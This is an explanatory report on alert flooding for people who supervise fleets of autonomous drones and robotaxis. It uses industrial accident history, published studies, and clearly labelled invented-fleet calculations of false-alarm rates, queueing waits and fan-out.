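# Alert flooding when one person supervises many autonomous vehicles

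## What the supervisor does, and why more alerts became a concern

In supervisory control, machines do a job by themselves while a person watches over them and steps in when needed. The supervisor of drones, robotaxis or other automated vehicles oversees them without steering them continuously. Software sends alerts to get the supervisor's attention. An alert flood is a period when alerts arrive faster than the supervisor can deal with them. Concern about this has grown as fleets have grown, because each added vehicle can raise alerts while the supervisor's time and attention stay the same.

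### What a shift looks like

Pilots at Wing, a drone-delivery company, oversee many flights at once across whole service areas, from an office that the company likens to an air traffic control centre (Wing, 2022). Navigation software plans the routes, and the aircraft fly them, check their own health, flag faults and respond to contingencies. An ordinary delivery needs nothing from a human, so the pilot watches the state of the whole operation and whatever the software has flagged.

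Robotaxis show more clearly how a person steps in. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, employs remote assistance agents who advise the driving software but do not drive the cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told a US senator its staff had never driven its cars remotely on American roads. Some of them could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. The car's software can also reject an agent's suggestion, Reuters reported. A special team in the United States responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

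About 70 of these agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control: the role of remote assistance* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each agent on duty. Having 70 agents on duty around the clock adds up to 11,760 working hours a week, or about 34 rides per hour worked, which leaves less than two minutes of an agent's time for each ride. These are averages (some cars are parked, and the 70 include the emergency team), but the arrangement can only work if most rides need little or no help. Other fleets are far smaller. In September 2025 the US aviation regulator allowed a single Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four drones, according to *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026), a statement by the drone maker Skydio.

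Some alerts are requests for help from a vehicle. Others come from an anomaly detector, software that flags when a vehicle or mission deviates from normal behaviour. The simplest detectors check one reading, such as engine temperature, against a fixed limit. Both kinds of alert add to the supervisor's workload, the demand that a task places on a person's time and mental effort, even when nothing is wrong, because the supervisor still has to check.

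Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large US military drone, for example, receive an alert when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. One possible cause is a flight mode that prioritizes speed and temporarily ignores altitude, in which case the aircraft will correct itself. Another is that the pilot has set the speed lever in the ground station less than fully forward to save fuel, in which case the aircraft will not correct itself. The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to look up several other pieces of information on separate displays to tell them apart. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013), which gives this example, is the paper that set out the worry about alert floods for unmanned vehicles most directly.

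A pilot who works through alerts in this way is doing reactive monitoring, which means finding and diagnosing problems only after an alert. Proactive monitoring means looking for deviations and predicting problems before they become serious. A companion paper, *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013), described the goal of supervisory control as staying abreast of a situation and intervening to keep it on track. A supervisor who spends the whole shift on alerts has no time to stay abreast of the situation.

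### Alarm floods in power plants and refineries

Operators of industrial plants faced alert flooding decades before drone fleets existed, though control rooms usually call alerts "alarms". A well-documented case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor was losing cooling water through a small break, and the operators misread what was happening and did not keep the emergency cooling running. If they had, the event would have stayed fairly insignificant.

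The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The control panel showed the pressure and temperature of the reactor's coolant, but it did not directly indicate that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. Despite the many signals, the operators had to work out this most important fact for themselves.

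A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that, even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. If 52 lit alarms are normal, operators can learn little from a lit alarm about whether they need to act. The Commission also reported that the plant's architect-engineer, Burns and Roe, had recognised the danger of too many alarms during the design stage, but nobody resolved it.

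We can't say that the alarms caused the accident, because the commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on the lessons of an earlier, similar accident, and nobody can know whether fewer alarms would have prevented it. The commission thought that the control room might be adequate for normal operation but found it seriously deficient in an accident. Fleet designers may likewise learn very little from a supervisor's screen working well in normal operation about how it will work when many things fail together.

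Older wired panels kept the number of alarms down because each new one took up space and needed its own wiring. Digital control systems then let engineers add an alarm by typing in a value, and engineers added many. Most of these alarms followed the simplest rule, sounding whenever one reading passed a set limit, whatever else was happening in the plant. Smallman and Cook linked this rule to alarm flooding, in which many readings pass their limits during a crisis and the operator gets a stream of alarms with little or no context for sorting them.

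Something similar happened at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales in July 1994. An electrical storm upset several parts of the plant on a Sunday morning, and about five hours later some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The control system had shown a valve as open when it was shut, while liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose only outlet was the pressure relief system. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the screens did not give them the overview they needed. Here too the alarms were one failure among several, along with poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

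### Bainbridge and the problem of watching a watcher

A tidier alarm list would help with some of this, but a deeper difficulty is that automation changes the person's job. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of this problem, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. One of the leftover jobs is to check that the automation is working, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

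People therefore cannot do the basic job of watching for rare faults, so an automatic alarm system has to do it for them. But the operator probably will not notice if the alarm system stops working, because people do not effectively monitor equipment that has behaved acceptably for a long time. Bainbridge accepted that people need artificial help to notice a rare event quickly, if necessary even "alarms on alarms". She also warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse the operator. She had already described the problem designers face, which is that supervisors miss things without alerts, but each added layer of alerts gives them one more thing to attend to.

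Help from a computer can also add more work than it saves. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer aiding than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The same could happen with an anomaly detector if the supervisor does not trust it and keeps looking at every vehicle while also going through the detector's output.

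But she also argues that operators who handle frequent alarms get regular practice in thinking about the process and controlling it. Operators lose that practice when they rarely have to intervene, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Minimizing alerts is therefore not obviously the right aim, even with a detector that never missed anything. *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly from process plants and flight decks, and it gives no figure for how many alerts are too many.

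### The forecast of 2013

Thirty years later, the US Department of Defense was planning to move from having a crew operate each unmanned vehicle to having one supervisor in charge of several vehicles and missions. Maia Cook and Harvey Smallman, of the research company Pacific Science & Engineering, studied what such a supervisor would need. There was reason to doubt the plan from the start, because control stations already had trouble supporting one vehicle at a time and an earlier attempt to have operators handle several Predator drones at once had had limited success.

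Cook and Smallman argue that the number of anomalies is likely to rise as vehicles and missions multiply, while human cognitive abilities stay relatively fixed. Future supervisors will have the same limited attention and memory as today's operators, and will work through problems just as slowly and one at a time. The alerts could therefore become unmanageable, and supervisors could respond late. Detection software, which is bought to help supervisors, could then increase their workload, worsen their performance and make monitoring even more reactive than before.

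The claim in that last step is conditional, since the software has the potential to do this "if not appropriately designed and tailored for this future scenario". Cook and Smallman thought that anomaly detection was well suited to automation, provided that someone could define normal performance, and they worked out what a good detector should tell its user. They objected to the alerts operators were getting at the time, which were uninformative, unprioritized and lacking in context, although the information needed to interpret them was often already somewhere in the system. They also warned against adding automation to monitor the automation, since that gives the supervisor yet another system to monitor, which is the same problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

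The evidence came from interviews with 27 experts on unmanned systems, conducted over four months in 2012. The experts were drawn from a Navy exercise, a military test site, a commercial drone provider and an Air Force training centre. They had worked with craft ranging from unmanned boats to Predator and Reaper drones. Twenty-two had operated vehicles, 19 had operated sensors and 11 had commanded missions, and many had done more than one of these jobs.

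The interviews ran in three stages, each building on the one before:

- Six experts corrected a draft table of the work, which listed what each role has to monitor, detect, assess and decide. An early version consisted of sticky notes on butcher paper, so that the experts would feel free to move things around.
- Thirteen experts from the commercial provider took coloured highlighters and marked who did each task at the time, and who ideally should do it some 20 years later, on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous. They marked the vast majority of existing tasks as fully human, and expected automation to help significantly with detection.
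- Eight Air Force trainers reviewed what information a detector would need and what it should report. They wanted the general type and severity of an anomaly immediately, and were content to look up details such as its exact expected duration.

This is decent evidence about the tools of 2012, because the experts knew them well and their workarounds reflected much the same problems as their complaints. Operators wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers to flag important readings and record starting values, much as nuclear plant operators had improvised in their control rooms.

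Cook and Smallman's study is much weaker as evidence about future floods. They were designing, as they acknowledged, for a situation and a group of users that did not yet exist. They asked the second group to assume that one person would manage many vehicles with much better automation, so the answers cannot show whether that would work. They did not count alerts or compare supervisors who had a detector with supervisors who did not. They cited a Defense Science Board report on military autonomy and a book on alarm management to support the claim about flooding. Nobody had measured the flooding, so the claim was a forecast based on expert interviews and experience in process control.

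The forecast's reliability depends on how closely a vehicle fleet resembles an industrial plant. Smallman and Cook visited an oil refinery and a chemical plant in Texas in 2011 and found much the same monitoring routine as among the military operators. They had some stake in the old displays being inadequate, since they were designing new ones for both fields, sponsored by the Navy's research office and the process-control company Emerson Process Management. Still, the work does seem similar. The machinery differs more. Pipes connect the parts of a refinery, so a problem in one part can spread and set off alarms in others. Two delivery drones on separate routes usually fail independently, unless they share a cause such as bad weather or a lost data link.

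The forecast also assumed that alerts would increase with the number of vehicles, which is true only if each vehicle keeps raising about as many alerts as it did. If a company doubles its fleet while better software halves the alerts from each vehicle, its supervisors will receive the same number as before. Wing and Waymo have both put many vehicles under few people by having the vehicles handle most situations on their own, which Cook and Smallman could only imagine in 2012. Whether a supervisor will be flooded with alerts therefore depends on how often each vehicle raises one and how quickly a person can clear it, not on fleet size alone.

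## Estimating how many alerts a fleet will produce

Before anyone buys a vehicle, a designer can roughly estimate how many alerts an anomaly detector will raise. The estimate has two parts, false alarms and true alerts.

A false alarm is an alert when nothing needs attention. A detector watches several indicators on each vehicle, such as battery voltage, motor temperature or distance from the planned route, and checks them at regular intervals. Each check is another chance to be wrong, so false alarms grow with the number of checks:

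*False alarms per hour = vehicles × indicators per vehicle × checks per hour × false-alarm probability per check*

True alerts depend on the base rate, which is how often real problems occur whether or not a detector notices them, and on the share of those problems that the detector catches:

*True alerts per hour = vehicles × problems per vehicle-hour × detection rate*

A vehicle-hour is one vehicle operating for one hour. A miss is a real problem for which the detector raises no alert. Misses don't appear on the supervisor's list, so a short list can also mean that the detector is failing to catch problems. If the vehicles can send requests for help, those requests are in addition to both totals.

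### An invented fleet

The following fleet of delivery drones is invented, and so are all its numbers. The assumptions are:

- One supervisor oversees 50 drones, all of them in the air.
- The detector checks 20 indicators on each drone once a minute.
- When nothing is wrong, each check has a 1 in 10,000 probability of raising a false alarm.
- Each drone has one real problem every 50 hours on average.
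- The detector catches 95% of real problems and raises one alert for each.
- The drones never ask for help, and every alert reaches the supervisor.

The detector makes 50 × 20 × 60 = 60,000 checks an hour, which produce 6 false alarms. The fleet has one real problem an hour, which produces 0.95 true alerts. The supervisor gets about seven alerts an hour, of which about 14% point to a real problem. This share is called the positive predictive value. The detector also misses one problem every 20 hours.

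Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Version of the invented fleet | False alarms per hour | True alerts per hour | All alerts per hour | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0.95 | 6.95 | 14% |
| 100 drones instead of 50 | 12 | 1.9 | 13.9 | 14% |
| 30 indicators per drone instead of 20 | 9 | 0.95 | 9.95 | 10% |
| False-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 0.95 | 60.95 | 1.6% |
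| One problem per drone every 500 hours | 6 | 0.095 | 6.1 | 1.6% |

The ten extra indicators track the mission, for example whether a parcel will arrive on time. Including them is realistic because Cook and Smallman expected supervisors to move from watching vehicles and sensors to watching the goals and status of missions. The table assumes, a little unfairly, that these indicators detect no problems the first 20 would have missed. If they do detect some, true alerts will rise too, but the three extra false alarms an hour will remain.

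The false-alarm probability has by far the largest effect. Even a detector that is right on 99.9% of normal checks would raise an alert every minute in this fleet.

### Why most alerts are false even with an accurate detector

The original detector raises a false alarm on only one normal check in 10,000, yet 86% of its alerts are false. In an average hour, it makes 60,000 checks and the fleet has one real problem, so it raises about six false alarms for each real problem. Catching every problem would increase the share of real alerts only from 13.7% to 14.3%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm probability would have to fall to about 1 in 63,000.

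In the last row of the table, the drones become ten times more reliable, and the share of real alerts drops to 1.6%, the same as when the detector becomes ten times worse. The fleet is much safer, but the supervisor gets almost as many alerts as before, and nearly all of them are false. More reliable vehicles therefore need better detectors if the supervisor is to keep taking alerts seriously.

Real problems can be much rarer than one in 50 hours. In *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work*, Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025) looked for accidents that an automatic monitor of ship traffic along the Swedish coast might have helped to prevent. From 759 incidents reported between 2016 and 2019, they removed injuries to people, small vessels, and events such as blackouts, where a warning from shore would probably have come too late. That left 35 groundings and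 5 collisions, or about ten a year for the whole coast. A monitor that checked every large ship around the clock would therefore have far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to detect a real problem. Only four of the 40 cases had enough recorded information to analyse, which is too few to establish a detection rate of 95%.

Outside transport, it is also common for most alerts to be false. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and reported that 83% were false. The survey came from a company that sells security software and so benefits if the problem looks large. For hospitals, they cite studies in which between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. These figures can't be used to predict the share of false alerts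 in a drone fleet, but they suggest that the 86% calculated from invented numbers is not unusually high.

The share of real alerts stays at 14% when the hypothetical fleet doubles from 50 drones to 100, because the number of vehicles appears in both formulas and cancels out. The supervisor gets twice as many alerts, however, and misses also double, to one every ten hours. A company that tracks only the share of real alerts would therefore see no change as its fleet grew, even if its supervisors were getting more alerts than they could handle.

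### Where the simple estimate goes wrong

Successive checks on one vehicle are not independent, because a motor that is running warm at 10:00 is probably still warm at 10:01. If its temperature stays above the limit for ten minutes, ten checks in a row will fail. Some programs would raise ten alerts, one for each failed check, and others would raise only one, when the reading first crosses the limit. In the invented fleet, if false readings always came in runs of ten and the software raised one alert per run, six failed checks an hour would produce 0.6 false alarms an hour.

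When a supplier quotes "1 in 10,000", a designer should ask whether that is the probability that a normal check fails or the probability that a new alert begins. If it is the second, the formula gives the right average even when checks are related, but the alerts will bunch together more than the designer would expect from the average. Readings that hover around a limit are especially troublesome because each crossing can start a new alert. Plant engineers call these repeated alerts chattering alarms, and a table of typical targets from the process-control company Emerson sets the acceptable number at zero.

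One fault can also trip several indicators. A failing battery might show up in the voltage, the temperature, the motor speed and then the altitude. If each detected problem in the invented fleet trips four indicators, the 0.95 problems produce 3.8 alerts, the total rises to 9.8 an hour, and the share of real alerts rises from 14% to 39%. The detector looks much better, but the supervisor learns of the same problems and has more messages to read. False alarms multiply in the same way when one bad sensor feeds several indicators. It is safer to count distinct problems as well as alerts.

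The assumption that probably fails most often is that "normal" stays the same. A drone flying into a strong wind uses more power than usual, and a detector that learned what is normal on calm days may flag it. New routes can have the same effect, as can a software update that changes how the vehicles fly. Suppose that wind raises the invented fleet's false-alarm probability to 1 in 1,000 during one hour in ten. The long-run average becomes 11.4 false alarms an hour, but no actual hour looks like that. Nine hours out of ten have about 6, and the tenth has about 60. (Weather can also cause real problems on many vehicles at once, which is a separate difficulty.)

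What counts as normal varies from place to place, as robotaxis show. Waymo is expanding to 15 US cities, and its cars keep meeting new situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A company that multiplies its alert rate in one city by the number of cities may therefore underestimate the total, at least at first.

Normal behaviour can even differ from one vehicle to the next. In design workshops run by Praetorius and colleagues, participants wanted a detector to compare each ship with its own voyage plan and with the usual movements of ships of its type and size. A ship that fails to make a planned turn may be in as much trouble as one that turns unexpectedly. They also wanted the detector to use past data to recognise deviations that a particular ship makes routinely. This would remove many repeated alerts but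 also hide some risk, since routine deviations can still be dangerous, as the participants acknowledged.

Finally, some false alerts have fixed causes and do not occur at random. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine's security display, which covers a network of nearly a thousand nodes. Some of its alerts come from faulty settings that the crew cannot correct at sea, and others have been present since the system was installed and never clear. A probability per check cannot describe an alert that is always on, so a designer has to find these alerts one by one and fix or remove them.

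### How the totals compare with industrial guidance

Industrial plants have long had targets for alarm rates. The best-known guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191 after its publisher, EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment. *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), in Plant & Works Engineering, reports that the fourth edition came out in November 2024 with new material on remote sites. The other two main documents are the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. EEMUA describes both as aligned with its guide, so agreement among the three does not count as three independent findings.

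The targets apply to each operator. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines the alarm rate as the number of alarms per operator in a given time, so a fleet with three supervisors has to work out how its alerts divide among them before comparing its figures with the targets. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that, under the guidance, an operator can manage a long-term average of at most 12 new alarms an hour. The Emerson table lists the same target and an action limit of 18 an hour. It also lists a target of fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods containing more than ten alarms. Anyone who has to demonstrate compliance should check these figures against the current editions.

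With one supervisor, the original invented fleet produces about 7 alerts an hour, or about 10 with the mission indicators, both below the target of 12. With 100 drones it produces 13.9, which is over the target but under the action limit of 18. The fleet would cross the target at about 86 drones and the action limit at about 130. The version with the worse detector produces 61 alerts an hour, more than three times the action limit.

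A fleet can still have floods that its average alert rate doesn't show. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is also the usual example of an alarm flood, and in Chemical Engineering's definition the flood lasts until a ten-minute period has fewer than five. If alerts arrived independently of one another, the original invented fleet would almost never have a flood, because it averages little more than one alert every ten minutes. With the worse detector, about 44% of ten-minute periods would contain more than ten alerts. Once a flood began, it would last about six hours on average, because periods with fewer than five alerts would be rare.

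Real alerts do not arrive independently, so a fleet with a low average alert rate can still have floods. Chemical Engineering reports that peaks in poorly performing plants commonly exceed 250 alarms in ten minutes, which independent alarms averaging 12 an hour could not plausibly produce. A designer should therefore look at the busiest ten minutes as well as the hourly average.

The figure of 12 alerts an hour is a weaker benchmark than its wide use suggests. Chemical Engineering calls such targets a reasonable starting point, but says that validating them will take more research on how operators perform. It advises plants to survey their operators and study their past alert floods before choosing a number. The benchmark is even more doubtful for fleets, because plant operators control one connected process that they know well, while a fleet supervisor may have to work out where a drone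 is and what it was doing before they can understand an alert. The hourly rate is also of little use without the time needed per alert, since 12 alerts take two minutes in total if each takes ten seconds, but the whole hour if each takes five minutes.

### What real fleets disclose

Robotaxi companies could replace much of this guesswork with measurements, but they keep the relevant figures private. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request remote assistance, per mile or per trip. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes continually and that companies' figures are not comparable.

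Waymo told the senator in a letter, published together with Aurora's, that it tracks requests by city, time of day and projected mileage to plan staffing. It also said that requests do not grow in step with miles, because software improvements have materially reduced the number of requests per mile. Nobody outside the company can check this claim or tell how large the reduction was.

The estimate depends heavily on the missing number, which is how often the cars ask for help. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that one of its roughly 70 agents is on duty. At a hypothetical rate of one request every 100 miles, each agent would get about 3 requests an hour, far below the industrial target. At one every 10 miles, also hypothetical, each would get about 34, nearly twice the action limit.

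Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its cars drive, partly because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. That may be a fair point about driving, but anyone planning the agents' work needs to know whether a request has already interrupted someone by the time the car withdraws it. Waymo's requests also range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, so even a published total would need breaking down by type.

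Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by March 2026. It attributed the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. This is good evidence that software can remove most requests of one kind. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, and Motional's letter does not give the total number of interactions.

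Treating a low request rate as a goal is also risky. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Koopman points out that a robotaxi that asks for help too often costs money and delays trips, while one that fails to ask may do something dangerous. He warns that counting requests works against safety if there is pressure to keep the count down. A falling rate is an improvement only if the vehicles still ask when they should.

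For now, a company starting a new fleet will mostly have to count its own alerts. False alarms are easy to count because there are so many. The invented fleet would produce 144 in a day of continuous flying, which is enough for a first estimate. The company would still need separate counts for windy days, new routes and each new software version. Misses are much harder to count because they leave no alert. At one miss every 20 hours, the company would have to search its flight records, maintenance reports and customer complaints for weeks before it could be at all confident that its detector catches 95% of problems.

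## Estimating how many alerts one person can handle

How many alerts a supervisor can clear depends mostly on how long each one takes. That time includes stopping their current task, working out what the vehicle was doing, fixing the problem, and then catching up on the other vehicles.

### What better software cannot speed up

Software can shorten the time each fix takes, but supervisors will still work through problems one at a time, as Cook and Smallman expected. Operators who tried a NASA control station gave similar feedback, according to the magazine Aerospace America. They did not expect to be able to monitor several vehicles at once, and wanted automation to handle the routine parts of the mission so that they could deal with emergencies.

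While a supervisor deals with one alert, the other vehicles keep moving, and the supervisor can lose track of them. Chancey and Politowicz (2024) give two psychological explanations in *NASA Study*, a set of slides on interruptions. Memory of a task decays while attention is elsewhere, and it decays more during longer interruptions. People also suffer from change blindness, which means failing to notice that something has changed since they looked away. A drone that changed course in the meantime may look normal to a supervisor who has just come back to it. Experts may have less trouble because they know how a typical situation develops.

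The experiments that Chancey and Politowicz list had inconsistent results. In one, students watched up to three videos at once, and interruptions lowered their scores for understanding the situation but not for perceiving what was there. In another, experienced operators who concentrated on a chat window performed worse than the other operators but answered questions about the situation with similar accuracy.

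Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (2023), tested interruptions on 39 people who had never used a robot-monitoring screen. Each participant watched video from either four or nine robots driving around a building, and reported any robot that stopped, went in circles or kept turning from side to side. They did this for two minutes at a time under three conditions:

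- In the first, nothing interrupted them.
- In the second, they had to break off to answer questions about a robot that might be faulty.
- In the third, they had to break off to retype a short message to a colleague.

The interruptions came after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring, and each participant went through all three conditions, in varying order.

The number of robots made a large difference. Most people with four robots caught more than 70% of the faults, while people with nine caught a smaller share and took longer. Interruptions had no measurable effect on the share caught or the time taken, but they raised participants' own ratings of workload. Messages raised these ratings more than questions about the robots did, and with nine robots the increase from the questions could have been chance. Participants also found it harder to switch to the messages than to the questions, and harder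 to return to the robots afterwards.

This doesn't show that interruptions are harmless, because the researchers didn't count all of the delay. If a robot failed while a participant was answering questions or typing, they measured response time only from when the participant returned to monitoring. In a real fleet, the vehicle would have been waiting since the failure. The task also needed little memory, as Dahiya and colleagues point out, since anyone can see from a few seconds of video that a robot is going in circles. An interruption could do more harm to a supervisor who has to remember which drone was low on battery before the last alert.

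The robots were also unusually unreliable. Each was faulty for nearly 30% of its recording, so two or three of the nine would have been faulty at a typical moment if nobody had reported any faults. The invented fleet has one real problem an hour among 50 drones. The experiment is good evidence that people struggle with more robots when every robot needs frequent attention, but it doesn't show how many reliable vehicles one person can supervise.

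### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage at once. The usual calculation uses two durations. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably on its own, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to spend on it before leaving it alone again.

While one vehicle works on its own, the supervisor can deal with others. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and adding the first vehicle gives the total:

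*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a vehicle can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. The supervisor can deal with four others in those 12 minutes, so the fan-out is five. If better navigation lets the vehicle work alone for 27 minutes, the fan-out rises to ten, even though the supervisor works no faster.

Automation can also shorten interaction time. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA simulation in which parts of the airspace closed without warning, so that pilots had to reroute several drones at once. Pilots with automated help responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly less workload. Pilots almost always avoided the closed airspace even without the help, so the automation mainly saved time and effort. The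 measured times may not carry over to real operations, because pandemic restrictions forced pilots to speak their commands to a researcher who worked the controls.

The fan-out formula describes a supervisor who goes from vehicle to vehicle without a pause, and vehicles that need help exactly when their turn comes. In practice vehicles have to wait, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the waits to the estimate. A set of MIT class slides on their work, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), defines three of them:

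- The interaction wait is the time the operator takes to understand a problem, solve it and carry out the solution.
- The queue wait is the time a vehicle waits while the operator deals with other vehicles.
- The situation-awareness wait is the time that passes before the operator responds to a new situation, for example because they have not noticed it.

The interaction wait mostly overlaps with interaction time, so only the other two waits add much time. Suppose each vehicle in the small example waits one minute in the queue and two more before the supervisor notices it. If those three minutes count as interaction time, the fan-out drops from five to 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3. This estimate is slightly too low, because the supervisor is helping another vehicle during the queue wait.

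In a simulation of identical, independent drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the waits cut the estimated capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost situation awareness. They also looked at a highly automated system that used management by exception, in which the operator steps in only when needed. Such a system should have shorter queues and interactions, but its estimated capacity still fell by 36% because operators were slow to realise that they were needed. The 67% is a maximum and the 36% applies to one kind of system, so the two figures do not give a range that covers every fleet.

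An alert can shorten the situation-awareness wait, but only if the supervisor notices and understands it.

Each drone in the invented fleet raises an alert about once every 7.2 hours, or 432 minutes. If we also assume, for illustration, that the supervisor takes an average of 90 seconds to deal with an alert, including the time needed to regain awareness of the situation, the fan-out is 432 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or 289 drones. This looks far too high, because a drone can raise an alert while the supervisor is still dealing with another.

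### The supervisor as a queue

A better estimate models alerts as a queue that the supervisor handles one at a time. At 90 seconds per alert, the supervisor can clear 40 alerts an hour. The original 50 drones produce 6.95 alerts an hour, so the supervisor spends about 17% of working time on alerts (6.95 ÷ 40). This share is called the supervisor's utilisation.

A standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time before the supervisor turns to an alert:

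*Average wait = utilisation ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)*

With 50 drones, 6.95 alerts come in per hour (the arrival rate), and the supervisor can clear 40 per hour (the service rate). The supervisor is therefore busy for 6.95 ÷ 40 = 0.174 of the time, and the average wait is 0.174 ÷ (40 − 6.95) = 0.0053 hours, or 19 seconds. Queueing theory also gives the share of alerts that wait longer than any chosen time.

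| Drones in the invented fleet | Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before attention | Alerts that wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.95 | 17% | 19 seconds | 1% |
| 100 | 13.9 | 35% | 48 seconds | 4% |
| 200 | 27.8 | 70% | 3.4 minutes | 25% |
| 250 | 34.8 | 87% | 9.9 minutes | 56% |
| 280 | 38.9 | 97% | 54 minutes | 89% |

Increasing the fleet by 12%, from 250 drones to 280, makes the average wait more than five times as long. Above 287 drones, alerts arrive faster than the supervisor can clear them, and the backlog grows without limit. The fan-out estimate is almost exactly the same number, so it is a poor size to plan for because it leaves the supervisor no free time.

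The wait climbs so steeply because the supervisor can't use quiet periods to work ahead. When several alerts arrive together, the supervisor can clear the backlog only in the time left over from handling new ones. With 50 drones, the supervisor could clear 33 more alerts an hour than arrive, but with 280 the surplus is about one an hour, so a backlog of five would take more than four and a half hours to clear.

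The number of drones one person can handle depends on how long a problem can safely wait. If no more than about 1% of alerts may wait longer than five minutes, one person can handle 50 drones. If an average wait of ten minutes is acceptable, the same person can handle 250. The acceptable wait would be much shorter for a delivery drone with a failing battery than for a parked robotaxi with a door left open.

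False alarms take up most of this capacity. Without them, 250 of the invented drones would produce 4.75 alerts an hour, and the average wait would be about 12 seconds instead of 9.9 minutes.

### Where the queue calculation is too optimistic

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Alerts arrive independently, at a steady average rate.
- Handling times average 90 seconds but vary in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short ones and a few long ones.
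- The supervisor takes alerts one at a time in order of arrival, finishes each one, and has no other work.
- The supervisor works equally fast however many alerts are waiting.
- The fleet has been running long enough for the averages to settle.

The assumption about handling times could make the waits in the table too long or too short. If every alert took exactly 90 seconds, the average waits would be half as long. If a few alerts took very long, they would delay every alert behind them. With a standard deviation of twice the average handling time, the average wait at 200 drones would be 8.5 minutes instead of 3.4. A designer should therefore record the full spread of handling times, not just the average. Waits are also longer when alerts arrive in bunches, as many do in practice.

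Real supervisors usually have other duties, such as talking to colleagues. Someone who spends a third of each hour on these can clear only about 27 alerts an hour. The 200 drones in the table would then produce more alerts than the supervisor could clear, even though the original calculation put utilisation at only 70%.

People also probably don't keep working at the same speed. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that when operators of several unmanned vehicles switched their attention inefficiently, the resulting delays were longer at high utilisation. Including this effect made their simulation more accurate, both in reproducing experimental results and in predicting results for other combinations of vehicles.

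Near full utilisation, a small loss of speed makes alerts wait much longer. In the invented fleet, ten extra seconds per alert would raise the average wait from 3.4 to 5.7 minutes at 200 drones, and from 9.9 to 46 minutes at 250. Supervisors slow down when they are already busy, which leaves them with even less spare time.

The last assumption makes the bottom row of the table overstate the wait during a single shift. The average wait would take days of continuous operation to reach 54 minutes, so a supervisor who starts with an empty list would not see it within eight hours. They would still probably hand over a longer list than they received.

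A common rule of thumb is to keep utilisation below 70%, which leaves the supervisor at least 18 minutes an hour for everything except alerts. Chancey and Politowicz trace the figure to a 2007 study of people supervising missiles, which suggested that performance drops significantly above that level. The threshold is a sensible warning level, but the study examined a very different job. The invented fleet would reach 70% utilisation at about 200 drones, when a quarter of all alerts would already wait more than five minutes.

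### Four aircraft or ninety

Experiments with people have produced widely varying estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle. Chancey and Politowicz collected estimates that include two, four, five and eight aircraft, as well as 12 missiles. They also note that the delivery company Zipline has had one person for 24 drones. Their own answer is "it depends", which they borrow from an earlier paper.

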